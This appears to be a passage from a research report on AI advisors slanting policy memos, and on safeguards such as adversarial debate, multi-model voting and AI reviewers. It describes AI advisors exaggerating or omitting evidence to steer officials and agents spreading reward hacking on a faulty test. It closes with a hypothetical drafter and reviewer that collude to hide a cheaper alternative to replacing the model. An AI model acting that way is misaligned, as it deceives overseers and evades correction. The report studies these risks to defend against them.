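An advisor who knows these weights can compensate by exaggerating. To bring the final forecast up to 600 in this example, the city's AI would have to recommend about 865. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that an advisor can reach its target exactly if it can predict the other source's answer and knows whether the person will ask for it. If the advisor can't tell whether the person will ask, no single recommendation works in both cases. But the advisor may still come close. In their model, the advisor's typical miss,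 at worst, is

t / (2 + t) × the gap between the advisor's target and the other source's answer,

where t is the other source's weight divided by the combined weight of everything else. Here t is 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39, so the advisor would miss by about 16 applications for every 100 in the gap. The model assumes that people take every number at face value. A real city manager might wonder why one system recommended 865 when everything else pointed to 500, and such doubts would limit how far an advisor could exaggerate.

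The players also often went without the second opinion when getting it took some effort. In some rounds they had to type a code within a few seconds to see the assistant's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and in 25% with a ten-character code, partly because some ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained it in these rounds. A busy minister would have different reasons for skipping a second opinion, but officials who are allowed to consult another source may still not do so.

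### Cadets and civil servants

Training for high-stakes decisions might make people harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

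On the easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. The two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often.

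The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in how the two groups responded to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of student it admits. The public had also become more familiar with AI between the two surveys. And it is easier for a cadet to compare a tail shape with a guide than for an analyst to work out which studies an AI left out.

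The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the advisor as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public responded almost equally to both descriptions. Giving weight to testing is sensible if the claims about it are true, but officers who do so would put too much trust in a model that had passed its tests while keeping a hidden objective.

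Older Dutch experiments, published in 2023, also found that civil servants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. Participants judged a teacher's performance after seeing a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm either. In one round, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

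These findings are evidence against the idea that officials obey a recommendation because a computer produced it, but they don't show that officials resist slanted advice. If an official trusts an AI only as much as a human expert, the AI can still mislead them as badly as a biased expert could.

### How policymakers read evidence

Research from before AI briefing tools shows where officials misread evidence that is in front of them. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated the probability of various effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw results from two hypothetical studies, and then estimated the probabilities again. Vivalt and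 Coville randomly varied whether one study's result was two percentage points better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether the margins of error were wide, narrow or missing.

The participants changed their views more after good news than after bad, and they paid too little attention to the margins of error. Vivalt and Coville estimate that these habits could lead people to expect a programme's effect to be almost 10% larger than a perfectly rational reader with the same starting beliefs would. People's 95% ranges for the true effect would also be 31% too narrow. An AI advisor could exploit this without misstating anything, by leading with an encouraging estimate and giving its uncertainty in a confidence interval that the reader is likely to ignore.

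Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they misread new evidence, so research experience did not obviously protect against misreading. People responded somewhat more sensibly to uncertainty when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville also note that more senior officials often lack time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in the survey. If so, a misreading could enter a briefing well before it reaches the minister.

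Researchers disagree about how readily policymakers change their minds. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors would pay to learn research findings and updated their beliefs when they heard them. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes an emerging consensus that policymakers strongly resist changing their beliefs and look for reasons to justify their first choices. Both could be true if the mayors had no firm view on the questions in the experiments. Slanted advice would then work best on unfamiliar questions, or when it supports what an official already wants to do. In the persuasion experiments, however, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially agreed less with the proposal (8.7 points against 3.7). Part of that difference may arise because people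 who already agree have less room to move.

### What would be different in a ministry

Accountability should make officials harder to mislead than paid volunteers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which being accountable to others reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for visible or elected decision-makers such as judges. The effect depends largely on what officials have to answer for. Public scrutiny of a final decision gives them little reason to check how a memo's evidence was chosen if nobody will ask about it.

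Ministers and their opponents also have staff. A finance ministry that doesn't want to pay for the energy minister's nuclear plant will look for the repair costs that the memo left out. In a choice experiment, Vivalt, Coville and Kc, in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, found that policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect on school enrolment was 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. This suggests that a trusted person's opinion can outweigh a considerable difference in the formal evidence, including evidence that an AI has slanted. But that protection fails if the local expert, or the finance ministry, formed a view by asking the same AI.

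Time pressure may make officials rely more on AI advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on decision aids. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research in aviation, medicine and the military that found people were especially likely to skip checking an automated system's advice when they had a lot else to think about. Ministers and commanders often work in those conditions.

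Checking less can even be a rational response to good advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who reasons correctly but finds investigation burdensome, and shows that useful AI advice can make the final decision worse. Suppose an official thinks a project is equally likely to succeed or fail. The official counts a wrong decision as a loss of 10 and the effort of a full investigation, which always gives the right answer, as a loss of 3. Without advice, guessing has an expected loss of 5, so the official investigates and gets every decision right. If an AI that is right 80% of the time gives its opinion, following it has an expected loss of 2, so the official skips the investigation and is wrong in one case out of five. The official saves effort, but the public is worse off because it bears the harm from the mistakes.

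A good track record makes this problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. By the time an AI advisor with a hidden objective slanted a memo, its users might have stopped checking its work, and might also have lost the habit of doing the analysis themselves.

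On this evidence, a single slanted memo probably won't overturn a firm position that an official's own staff support. It could plausibly tip a close decision on an unfamiliar subject, especially if the official has to decide quickly and nobody else has looked at the underlying evidence. Ministries make many decisions like that, so a shift too small to notice in any one decision could still change policy if the slant always favored the same side.

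The biggest unknown is the effect of repeated use. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments talked to unfamiliar AI models, while an official may use the same office tool every day and come to rely on it. Each conversation could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Alternatively, the official could learn the tool's tendencies and begin to discount them, which is easier when its mistakes come to light than when it leaves something out. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among their questions for future research.

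## Does a second AI arguing the other side help?

An official who reads one AI-drafted memo sees only the arguments the AI included. Adversarial review requires a person or another AI to argue against a draft before an official uses it. Governments have long asked people to play devil's advocate, but staff time limits how often this happens. An AI can write a rebuttal in minutes, so a ministry could require one for every important memo.

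### How the review would work

Suppose an AI has drafted the energy minister's memo on an ageing nuclear plant and recommends running it for ten more years. The ministry gives a second AI the draft, all its source documents and the search terms used to find them. The second AI is told to make the best case against the recommendation and can run its own searches. It searches for cost overruns and finds studies that the draft omits. It also points out that a stricter safety standard takes effect in two years, and proposes a three-year extension instead. The first AI answers these points and the second replies. An official who can open every cited source then decides which objections stand and whether the memo needs rewriting.

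An AI arguing the other side can catch slant in a memo that contains no false statements because, unlike a fact-checker, it has a reason to look for what the memo leaves out.

In what AI safety researchers call debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know less than either, picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves, on the theory that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In an earlier experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant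 evidence.

### Why two biased advisors can be better than one

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the old belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In its model, the official can verify any evidence the parties provide. An official who knows the subject and understands what each party wants may not need competition, but competition is not generally enough for an official who lacks that knowledge. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, the official needs less expertise and less suspicion, because whatever the truth is, one of the parties gains by revealing it.

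In the earlier security briefing example, an advisor who always wants action flags 60 cases out of 100, of which only 30 are real. The official acts whenever a case is at least 50% likely to be real, and so acts on all 60. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds an opponent who never wants action. In its courtroom version, the opponent is a defence attorney facing a prosecutor.

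Suppose the opponent can demand a second analysis of the flagged cases. It chooses an analysis that identifies one real threat with certainty and reveals nothing more about the rest. The official acts on that case but ignores the other 59, because only 29 of them (49%) are real threats. Without the second analysis, the official would have acted on all 60.

The advisor can respond with an analysis that exposes one false alarm. That leaves 58 unresolved cases, of which 29 (50%) are real threats, so the official again acts on all of them. The opponent then identifies another real threat, the advisor exposes another false alarm, and this continues until they have sorted all 60 cases. The official ends up acting on only the 30 real threats and is right in all 100 cases instead of 70.

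Neither side wanted the official to know the truth, but as long as any doubt remained, one of them could gain from another analysis. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that when both sides choose their analyses at the same time, full information is the only stable outcome in this example.

### What the theory requires

The two sides must want opposite things. Gentzkow and Kamenica change their trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally. The attorneys still disagree about the verdict, but both would rather not show terrorist groups how the CIA interrogates people. If they care moderately about keeping this secret, the judge may finish the trial only 75% sure of the answer, and if they care enough, neither reveals anything. Two AIs reviewing the nuclear memo could also share an interest, or just a blind spot, and then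 neither would mention the problem.

Both sides also need access to the same evidence. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), two drug companies each decide whether to publish full test results for their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work.

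If both companies publish results for their own drugs, each sells to 34% of customers. If neither publishes, each sells to 25%. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If each company could also publish results for its rival's drug, full disclosure would be a stable outcome.

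Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition can leave people less informed than collusion would unless each side could, on its own, add any evidence that all the sides together could supply. An opposing AI that receives the nuclear memo but not the ministry's cost data falls far short of that condition. For intelligence reports, the second AI would need access to the same classified material as the first.

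The theory also assumes that the parties can't forge evidence. A real AI can invent a study, so every claim needs a source someone can open. A judgment such as "better supported" has no such source, so the opponent can dispute it but can't prove it wrong.

In these models, disclosing evidence takes no resources, and the official can absorb any amount of it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure does take resources, a second advisor can make things worse, because each advisor may disclose less when it expects the other to disclose more. AI makes evidence easy to produce, but officials still need time to read it. An opponent could bury a good memo under dozens of minor points, and a drafter could do the same to a good objection. In Hackenburg's experiments, persuasion tended to increase with the number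 of claims, whether or not they were accurate. A strict word limit for both sides would help prevent this.

Having the AIs take turns can also weaken competition between them. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that a party may withhold information it would like the official to have if it expects the other side to respond with something worse. A ministry could reduce this risk by having both AIs submit their evidence before either sees the other's.

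### Debate and consultancy with human judges

The most relevant early experiment used questions on which people already had strong views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, then judged them again after questioning either two AIs arguing opposite sides or one AI arguing for an assigned answer. The single AI's assigned answer was correct about half the time. Every AI advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, and had reference sources to cite.

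Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61% to 60%. The correlation between final verdicts and the truth was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy (1 means every verdict was right, and 0 means verdicts were unrelated to the truth). Much of debate's advantage came from people keeping their correct answers. People with mainstream views switched from a correct first answer to a wrong final one in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's accuracy advantage was under 5 points and could be due to chance.

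Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. The experiment tested consultancy, two forms of debate and two forms of group deliberation, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing the consultant and both debaters. In the second form of debate, the final question was about a related point that the debaters had not discussed.

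| What participants saw or did | Correct before | Correct after the AI's arguments | Correct after group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% | – |
| Debate, same question | 41% | 58% | – |
| Debate, related question | 51% | 58% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50% | 54% | 57% |

Of these changes, only the gain from debate on the same question was statistically significant. That group also started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. A 58% success rate is still poor for anyone making an important decision. Debate seems to help people who know little about a subject, but on this evidence it doesn't come close to replacing expertise.

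Group discussion added almost nothing, but combining people's separate verdicts worked better. Majority votes were right 63% of the time after debate, up from 43% before it, and votes weighted by confidence reached 65%. A ministry that asks several officials to read an exchange should therefore collect their verdicts separately. Participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same pool, so an official who is still unsure after reading both sides has a reason to ask for more evidence.

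Carro and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, but did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when nobody had such an advantage. Debate may therefore help a minister who has read only a two-page memo much more than an analyst who has read all 300 pages behind it.

### Can another AI be the judge?

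A busy ministry might have a cheaper AI read the debate and report the winner. Carro and colleagues tested this too, and the results were mixed. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that change could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right answer 13% of the time before debate and 8% after it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% but was still usually wrong. Human judges, by contrast, switched from wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse.

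Part of the explanation may be that the AI judges already knew most of the relevant facts, so debate could add little. Those that answered wrongly often did so because the researchers had told them to hold a false belief. None of the judges was among the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But because results differed between models, a ministry can't assume that debate will help an AI judge just because it helps people. It would have to test the particular model first, on questions whose answers the ministry already knows.

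### When one side is plainly right

Giving equal space to both sides can make a settled question look open, a problem known as false balance. The COVID-19 experiment shows what this could cost. When the single advisor was right, participants ended up right in about 84% of sessions, and when it was wrong, in about 37%. After debate they were right 70% of the time. If an advisor is right with probability p, consultancy and debate do equally well when

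84p + 37(1 − p) = 70,

which gives p of about 0.70. With an advisor that is right 90% of the time, consultancy would yield about 79% correct verdicts, nine points more than debate. This is a rough comparison, because people who knew how reliable the advisor was would probably have treated it differently.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) came closer to that situation by telling 192 participants that an AI was right most of the time. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. All participants could question the AI, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

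Reading both sides did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 73% for people who read both and 69% for those who did not. Neither group was more accurate than the AI alone. People who read both sides did better when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. But their confidence matched the truth less well overall, partly because people who simply trusted the AI were usually right.

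Letting officials check the advice alone may not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to research 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes each, after seeing an AI's answer. The participants became more confident in the AI's answers even when those were wrong. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, but they did no better than the rest. Such a list is apparently a weaker challenge than an argument for the other answer.

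Debate helps when the first advisor is wrong but has a downside when it is right. A ministry should therefore not decide whether to use debate from the advisor's average accuracy alone, because an AI with a hidden objective could still have excellent average accuracy. It makes more sense to require an opposing AI where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, and to skip it for routine summaries. The official should also see how strong each side's evidence is, so that nine good studies on one side and one bad study on the other don't look evenly matched.

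### An opponent that gives in

Developers train AI assistants to be truthful and agreeable, which can make them poor opponents. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to stick to the assigned position because they might otherwise have ended up expressing the same view in different words. In a ministry, a half-hearted opponent could do harm by praising the memo, suggesting two small edits and leaving the minister with the impression that the recommendation had survived a challenge.

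The opposing AI may also try to please the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which four AI models were given a description of a judge and chose which side of a moral or political question to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge seemed to favour, even though it conflicted with the view they had given before. The simplest precaution is not to tell the opposing AI what the minister thinks.

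An opposing AI that is forbidden to concede will manufacture doubt about a sound memo. The ministry could instead require it to present its strongest objection, with sources, and then state separately whether that objection should change the recommendation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar role in AI training, a critic whose job is closer to checking an answer than to arguing for its opposite. Carro and colleagues report that this method helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

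### A stronger debater on the wrong side

Debate relies on the truth giving one side an advantage, but a skilled advocate might overcome that advantage. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. They also describe an experiment where AI debaters learned to exploit an AI judge during training, although accuracy on mathematical problems still improved.

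A more persuasive AI is probably more dangerous as a lone advisor than as one of two debaters. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with lone advisors that were more persuasive. This made the judges less accurate when the advisor argued for a wrong answer half the time. When two AIs debated instead, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But those results don't show what happens when the wrong side has the better debater.

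A ministry could test whether one AI's greater skill is deciding the debate by running it twice and swapping the AIs' positions. If the plant's ten-year extension wins only when the stronger model defends it, the result reflects the models' unequal skill more than the merits of the extension. Using two copies of one model avoids unequal skill, but the copies will tend to miss the same things.

Narrowing the dispute can also reduce the advantage of eloquence. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs break a complex disagreement into simpler points that a weaker judge can check. For the nuclear plant, the AIs might find that their cost estimates differ mainly because one study leaves out new steam generators. A junior analyst can check that in a few minutes, without deciding which AI argued better. But this works only if the AIs identify the points that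 divide them, and an AI with something to hide could direct attention to a different point.

### Values and forecasts

The experiments with human judges used questions with known answers. Ministers often have to decide questions without a known answer, such as how much extra risk people near the plant should accept in return for lower bills.

The closest test is a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, though the only judge was also an AI model. Models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given beforehand. Yet when another model compared the arguments directly, it tended to rate those against a model's own view as better. If the drafting AI already favours nuclear power and a copy of it argues against the plant, the draft may start with an advantage unrelated to the plant's merits. The last speaker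 also had an advantage in debates where the AIs took turns, which is another reason to have both sides write at the same time.

These questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate led to better choices. On a question of values, a useful debate would show the minister who bears the risk and who gets the savings under each option. The minister should then choose between the options rather than judge which side won the debate.

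Forecasts are different because officials can eventually compare them with what happened. Nobody can check today whether repairs will cost more than a new gas plant, but the AIs can dispute how often similar repairs went over budget, and an official can check those figures. A ministry could also record each side's forecasts and score them later. The scores would come too late for the decision about this plant, and the ministry would need many of them to tell which AI deserved more trust.

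## Do several models give independent opinions?

A ministry that doesn't trust one AI advisor could put the same question to three, each from a different company, and follow the majority. Unlike a debate, this needs no assigned sides or judge. But a second or third opinion adds information only if the models tend to go wrong on different questions. If their errors are correlated, meaning they get the same questions wrong in the same direction, their agreement may be worth little more than one model's answer.

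### How shared errors weaken a majority

Suppose an official asks three models whether a safety standard applies to the ageing nuclear plant, and each model gets such yes-or-no questions wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two models happen to err at once:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If half of each model's errors are shared by all three, perhaps because all three learned the same outdated rule, they are wrong together on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of questions. If all the errors are shared, the majority is wrong on 10%, the same as a single model.

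| Errors common to all three models | Majority wrong | Wrong when all three agree | Wrong majorities with one model dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.8% | 13% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 0% |

If three models make errors independently and all give the same answer, that answer is wrong about once in 700 cases. If they share half their errors, it is wrong about once in 17. Shared errors also remove most of the warning an official would get from a dissenting model. When the majority is wrong, one model almost always disagrees if errors are independent, but only 13% of the time if half are shared.

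For cost estimates and forecasts, an official would average the answers instead of counting votes. If n advisors have errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two advisors' errors, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent advisors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0, n advisors count as n independent ones, but if r is 1, they count as only one, however many the official consults. For values in between, extra advisors soon add little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, three advisors count as 1.5, and a hundred count as just under 2.

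A second AI doesn't protect against a slant it shares with the first. In Liu and Sinchaisri's city forecasting exercise, two AIs together influenced players' forecasts about as much as the city's AI did alone, so a slant shared by both would have moved the forecasts by about the same amount.

### How much models' errors overlap

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so Spiro could calculate each model's error on every question. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. It averaged 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At that level, three models count as

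3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78) = 1.2 independent advisors,

and no number of further models would bring the figure above 1.3.

Part of this correlation comes from unforeseeable events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.16 to 0.18. Yet if each model's forecast had been the crowd's forecast plus independent noise, the models' errors would still have had a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation is therefore not a pure measure of shared flaws, although averaging would still have helped as little as the formula implies. Spiro contrasts it with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

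All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't measure this shared bias, and averaging the forecasts can't remove it. An official who asked all three whether a neighbouring state would close its border would probably get three inflated estimates.

Questions about established facts avoid the problem of unforeseeable events. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a separate collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated advisors would match more often than random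 choice implies. But a ministry that relies on the majority answer can still be misled by shared errors, whatever their cause.

A vote among several models can be less accurate than some of those models alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The most popular answer was right 84.3% of the time. Four models did better on their own, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 90.5% of the time.

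Part of the shortfall came from the weaker models, some of which were right less than 60% of the time. But 15 independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have produced a correct majority on roughly 98% of questions. When the actual models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Voting can still be better than relying on one typical model. The Colombian vote beat the average model by about ten points. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes programming experiments with similarly mixed results. In one, a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

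### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train most large models on overlapping collections of public text, so a common error in that text can end up in all of them. Some developers also train one model on another's outputs, called distillation, which can pass on the first model's mistakes. Ghanem adds that models may share a base model, go through similar later training, or receive the same prompts and search results. If a ministry's archive contains one flawed cost study on the nuclear plant, three unrelated models that search the archive may all repeat its conclusion.

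Missing documents have the same effect. Several of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a government resolution that the researchers had not given the models, and another depended on a court ruling probably too recent to be in their training data. Giving the models the resolution might have solved that problem, while adding a sixteenth model would not have.

Models may share some errors because they learned human biases from human writing. Spiro found that the models overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of events as human forecasters had before ChatGPT's release. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the comparison used only five subject categories.

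Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the questions that the 71 models answered, two models from the same company matched on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched more than 13 points more often than average pairs. A ministry that buys the three most accurate models may therefore get three that make similar errors. Those models will make fewer errors, but when one is wrong, the others are less likely to reveal it.

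### Buying from several vendors

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their opinions are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. In the Colombian test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5.

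Governments have other reasons to use several vendors. In the April 2026 speech about AI coworkers, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, argued that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI. Defense One reported that the agency wanted to use several vendors so that it could preserve its operational freedom. Ellis did not name a company, but earlier that year Anthropic had refused to relax its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools.

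Contracts with several companies might protect an agency against losing a supplier but do little to give it independent opinions. The agency can swap models more easily if they behave alike, but it needs models that fail differently to get independent opinions.

Researchers have tried to predict which models will fail together without first collecting their mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts. They used a compression program to measure how many patterns each pair of models shared in their answers, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

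Pairs of models whose writing patterns differed more failed together less often on all ten tests, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, joint failure fell from 0.17 among the most similar pairs to 0.09 among the most different, which is still above chance.

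Differences in what the answers meant barely helped, by themselves, to predict joint failure, which was 0.14 for both the most similar and the most different pairs. An official who sees two models' memos make different points therefore can't conclude that the models have different blind spots. The compression method could help a ministry choose which models to test, but it is too weak to replace testing them.

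### Does an AI reviewer stay independent of an AI drafter?

An office may have one model draft a memo and another check it. A checker that tends to make the same errors as the drafter will approve them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They had nine models grade other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

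One grader, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from a larger Meta model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Meta's model 51%. This may have happened without the grader recognising a model from its own family. Kim and colleagues explain that a model grading from its own knowledge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, so a weak reviewer could make a good memo worse.

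AI models may also favour their own writing. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models used as graders were biased towards their own outputs. An office that let a model choose between the model's draft and an analyst's could therefore discard the better one. The analyst's draft may often be better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

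An independent reviewer might also lose its independence by working alongside the drafter. The best evidence on how AI agents influence one another is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. They could report the fault, submit a correct program that failed that test, or break their instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

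Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But cheating still spread, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too.

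These results suggest that an office should be careful about what its AI reviewer reads. If the reviewer can see a long file of approved memos that all omit the costs of closing a plant, it may treat the omission as normal. But the results don't show that a reviewer would start approving slanted memos. The tasks were all programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and a cheat that works is easier to copy than a subtle choice of evidence.

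Starting each review in a new session would probably help. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%.

Warnings helped too, especially before anyone had accepted a cheat. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced that to 12, and a second to 2. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. If briefing tools respond the same way, a reviewer's objections should reach the other AI systems before a flawed memo goes on file as approved.

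The choice of model also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so a ministry can't assume that one company's models will always be more independent reviewers.

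### Shared mistakes and shared aims

The studies of forecasts, exam questions and legal questions measured shared mistakes. Each model was presumably trying to answer correctly, and their errors overlapped because of what they had learned or lacked. Misaligned AI advisors may instead share an aim that leads them to mislead the official in the same way.

Suppose a ministry uses one copy of a model to draft memos and another to review them, and the model has a hidden objective of staying in use. The ministry tests the pair on a thousand old memos about pensions and power plants, and the reviewer catches nearly all the drafter's errors. When the ministry then asks for a memo on whether to replace the model, the drafter leaves out the cheapest alternative and the reviewer doesn't object. The test accurately measured how well the reviewer catches errors in ordinary memos, but those memos gave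 the copies no reason to act on their objective.

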